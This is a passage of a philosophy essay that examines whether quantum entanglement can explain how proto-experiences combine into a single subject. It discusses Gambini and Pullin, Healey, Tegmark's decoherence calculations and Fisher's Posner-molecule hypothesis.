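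A defender of part-whole supervenience has two main options for entangled particles. One is to say that particles from singlet and triplet pairs do differ in themselves, because each carries a mark left by the interaction that entangled it. The mark would have an effect only in combination with the partner's mark, so it would not be the kind of instruction that Bell excluded. The other option is to deny that total spin, or whatever the joint state describes, is intrinsic to the pair. On some versions of Bohm's theory, a pair's quantum state summarises its relations to everything else in the universe, and all of that supervenes on the positions of particles throughout space and time.

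Both options have drawbacks. On the first, no measurement on a single particle could detect the proposed marks. On the second, a pair's spin depends on distant, seemingly unrelated things. Miller grants that the most plausible interpretation of quantum mechanics may turn out to be holistic, but she argues that the conclusion needs an extra assumption, roughly that a holistic structure must produce the behavior that the holistic predictions describe. People who regard laws as summaries of what happens, as Lewis did, already reject assumptions of this kind.

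In *A pragmatist view of the metaphysics of entanglement*, Healey (2016) notes that entanglement is in the first place a relation between mathematical representations, and is a physical relation only if quantum states are part of physical reality. He thinks quantum states are objective but serve to guide an observer's expectations, and concludes that quantum theory supports no general metaphysical holism.

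This matters for step 4 of the panprotopsychist account, which treats a change from two states to one joint state as two proto-subjects merging. Gambini says the solution works whether a quantum state is real or represents an observer's knowledge, since either way it concerns a system's dispositions. But if the state represents knowledge, replacing two states with one changes how an observer should predict results and doesn't have to change how many things there are. Someone who takes this view would have to add the merging as a separate hypothesis.

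Healey's encyclopedia entry raises the further difficulty of deciding which things are the parts. A hydrogen atom consists of an electron and a proton, whose states are entangled. Physicists can also describe the same atom, in the same state, as two other subsystems whose states are not entangled. One is the atom's centre of mass, which moves as a single particle would, and the other is the position of the electron relative to the proton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can draw metaphysical conclusions from entanglement "without first deciding which quantum systems are physical parts".

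If merging follows entanglement, the first division gives one proto-subject and the second gives two. For hydrogen, it is reasonable to reply that the electron and the proton are the real parts, since they can exist separately, whereas a relative position cannot exist without the things it relates. But the number of subjects then depends on a prior fact about which divisions are real, and the mathematics of entanglement does not supply that fact.

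### What physicalists can say

If part-whole supervenience does fail, a physicalist can still include the joint states of entangled systems in the base for experience. These states are less mysterious than Broad's emergent properties because predicting them requires no extra law about complex systems. If two particles start out unentangled, their initial separate states and the law governing their interaction are enough to predict the resulting entangled state, even though their separate states after the interaction do not determine it. Gambini and Pullin similarly say that quantum emergence is not radical, because the theory that describes the parts also yields the properties of the whole.

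Gambini and Pullin argue for a different reason that quantum mechanics undermines physicalism. The usual causal argument for physicalism relies on causal closure, but in quantum mechanics, as they interpret it, earlier events fix only the probability that an electron will land at a given point on a plate. David Papineau replies that closure can be restated so that earlier physical events fix the probabilities of later ones. Gambini and Pullin answer that this excludes non-physical influences only if we assume that the actual results are merely random. They point out that letters occur in English with stable frequencies, yet people use them to say things. Similarly, experience might influence which neurons fire without changing the probabilities.

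The comparison with English is not quite right, because letters in a text also depend on one another. A "q", for example, is nearly always followed by a "u". Quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to whole sequences of results as well as to single ones. If Ann's experiences made certain sequences of firings more common than the theory predicts, her brain would break the rule that regularism treats as having no exceptions. If they did not, nobody could distinguish the influence of her experiences from chance. The proposal is consistent, but it has no more observable support than the view that the firings are random.

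### Where one subject ends

Entanglement is very common. Gambini and Pullin themselves emphasise that the electrons in an atom are entangled, and that interactions usually produce entangled states. If every entangled system were a single subject, Ann's entangled system would include whatever it had recently interacted with, such as the surrounding water molecules and eventually the air in the room. Silberstein quotes Healey and Uffink's remark that, if quantum states never collapse, the only system with definite physical properties is probably the universe as a whole. In that case, the account would make the universe the only subject, rather than Ann.

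The panprotopsychist can answer that states do change abruptly when events occur. On this view, a subject lasts from one event to the next, and an event breaks some of the links between a system and its surroundings. This gives subjects limits, as long as such events really happen. Interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about whether they do, but Gambini and Pullin list several on which they do, including the Copenhagen interpretation and one they call the Montevideo interpretation.

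Events alone do not determine the boundary, because entanglement comes in degrees. A pair of particles with amplitude √0.99 for ↑↓ and √0.01 for ↓↑ is very slightly entangled, and nearly every measurement will give the results expected of two independent particles. It is hard to believe that the two have fully merged into one subject, and it is unclear what partial merging would be. One could require that a subject be a system in a pure state, meaning a definite joint state, whose parts lack pure states of their own. The singlet pair meets this condition exactly. But a system in a pure state is not entangled with anything outside it, and no group of particles in a warm brain is likely to be completely isolated. A workable rule would need a threshold, and nothing in the theory determines where to put it.

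### Whether a joint state is felt as one

Total spin shows that a whole can have a definite property when its parts have no definite property of that kind, but not that there is anything it is like to be the whole. A physicist can calculate that a pair has a total spin of 0 without learning anything about experience, and a zombie's particles could be entangled exactly as Ann's are.

Gambini and Pullin accept this. They write that quantum emergence "could not by itself explain the phenomenal properties of consciousness", and that it leads to human consciousness only if the elementary states and events already have a phenomenal side. Their account therefore depends on the usual arguments for Russellian monism and is open to the same doubts.

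Suppose the singlet pair has an inner side. To conclude from the pair's single joint state that this inner side is a single experience, or even a single proto-experience, we must assume that the inner side is unified wherever the physical state is. Russellian monists can plausibly accept this, since the inner side is supposed to be what physics describes from outside. But a critic can still conceive of an entangled system in which separate qualities are correlated exactly as the joint state requires, without any subject who has them together. Goff's argument about panpsychist zombies seems to apply again, with entanglement in place of the physical relations he considered.

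The proposal has one advantage over Goff's phenomenal bonding. Goff could describe bonding only by its result, whereas physicists can define entanglement independently and test for it. But the proposal still gives no reason to think that entanglement, rather than some other relation, unites experiences.

### Whether brains can sustain entanglement

Gambini and Pullin say that their solution requires many particles in entangled states that extend across large regions of the brain and are coupled to neurons. Gambini concludes more cautiously that if experiments find robust entangled states coupled to the firing of neurons, some form of panprotopsychism will be extremely plausible.

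The main physical obstacle is decoherence, in which interactions with the surroundings destroy a system's observable superpositions. If a grain of dust in water were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first collision with a water molecule would for practical purposes destroy the superposition. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast this would happen to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. In the superposition, each of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and any collision sensitive to its position would disturb the state. Tegmark considered collisions with other ions and with water molecules, as well as the electrical pull of more distant ions.

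Tegmark's decoherence times range from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, including those for excitations in microtubules, the hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape. The processes that matter for thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the slowest decoherence is about ten billion times faster than the fastest of these processes. He concluded that the brain is a classical system for the purposes of understanding cognition.

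His calculation was partly aimed at Roger Penrose, who had suggested that microtubules act as a quantum computer. Stuart Hameroff, who developed that theory with Penrose, and Jack Tuszynski criticised the calculation, but *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that their criticism contains a mistake about the temperature at which decoherence occurs. Henry Stapp replied in an article with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), that his own quantum theory of mind relies on decoherence and does not need long-lived coherence. Gambini and Pullin cannot use this defence because they need entanglement to last.

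They rely instead on the physicist Matthew Fisher's proposal about phosphorus nuclei. Tegmark's figures are for moving ions and microtubules, whereas nuclear spins can be much better shielded. In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) identifies phosphorus as the only biological element whose nuclear spin could serve this purpose.

1. Cells release energy by breaking down the molecule ATP, which can produce pyrophosphate, an ion that contains two phosphorus nuclei.
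2. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate into two phosphate ions. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), the reaction depends on the nuclear spins and strongly disfavours the triplet states, so the two nuclei emerge in the singlet state.
3. Outside the cell, phosphate ions bind with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, Ca₉(PO₄)₆, which protect the spins for a long time. If two entangled phosphates end up in different clusters, the clusters are entangled.
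4. Neurons take in these clusters when they recycle the membrane of the small sacs that hold their chemical messengers.
5. Inside a neuron, two clusters may bind together and then dissolve, releasing calcium. The calcium triggers the release of more messenger molecules, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire.

The nuclear spins affect whether two clusters bind because the spins are linked to how the clusters rotate. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares this with a proposed quantum computer in which engineers would read a nuclear spin through an electron coupled to it. In the brain, binding would read out the spin. If clusters in two neurons were entangled, the neurons' firing would be correlated in a way that no classical signal between them explains.

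Fisher began from reports about lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. According to Gambini and Pullin, rats given the isotope lithium-7 became slower, while lithium-6 enhanced their abilities. The two isotopes behave alike chemically but have different nuclear spins, and lithium-6 keeps its quantum coherence for minutes, compared with seconds for lithium-7. These reports suggest that nuclear spin might affect behaviour, but the isotopes also differ in mass, and even an effect of nuclear spin need not involve entanglement between distant neurons.

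*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) treats Fisher's mechanism as an interesting way for well-protected spins to influence chemistry, somewhat like a mechanism that may allow animals to sense magnetic fields. It concludes that the spins might change reaction rates in an otherwise classical network, but would hardly amount to a form of cognition that a classical brain could not have. Gambini and Pullin need still more than Fisher does, because a single subject on their account requires one entangled system, whereas correlated firing could come from many separate entangled pairs, each with its own joint state.

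Gambini and Pullin also mention photons as a possible carrier of entanglement, citing work from 2024. Entanglement could not replace ordinary connections between neurons, whatever carried it. Ann's results look random no matter what Bo chooses to measure, so she cannot use them to receive a message from him. For the same reason, entanglement between the hemispheres of a split-brain patient would not allow the left hemisphere to name an object that only the right had felt. A defender of quantum panprotopsychism could say that entanglement unifies experience without making information available, but the split-brain experiments test only access unity, so they would then give no evidence for that claim.
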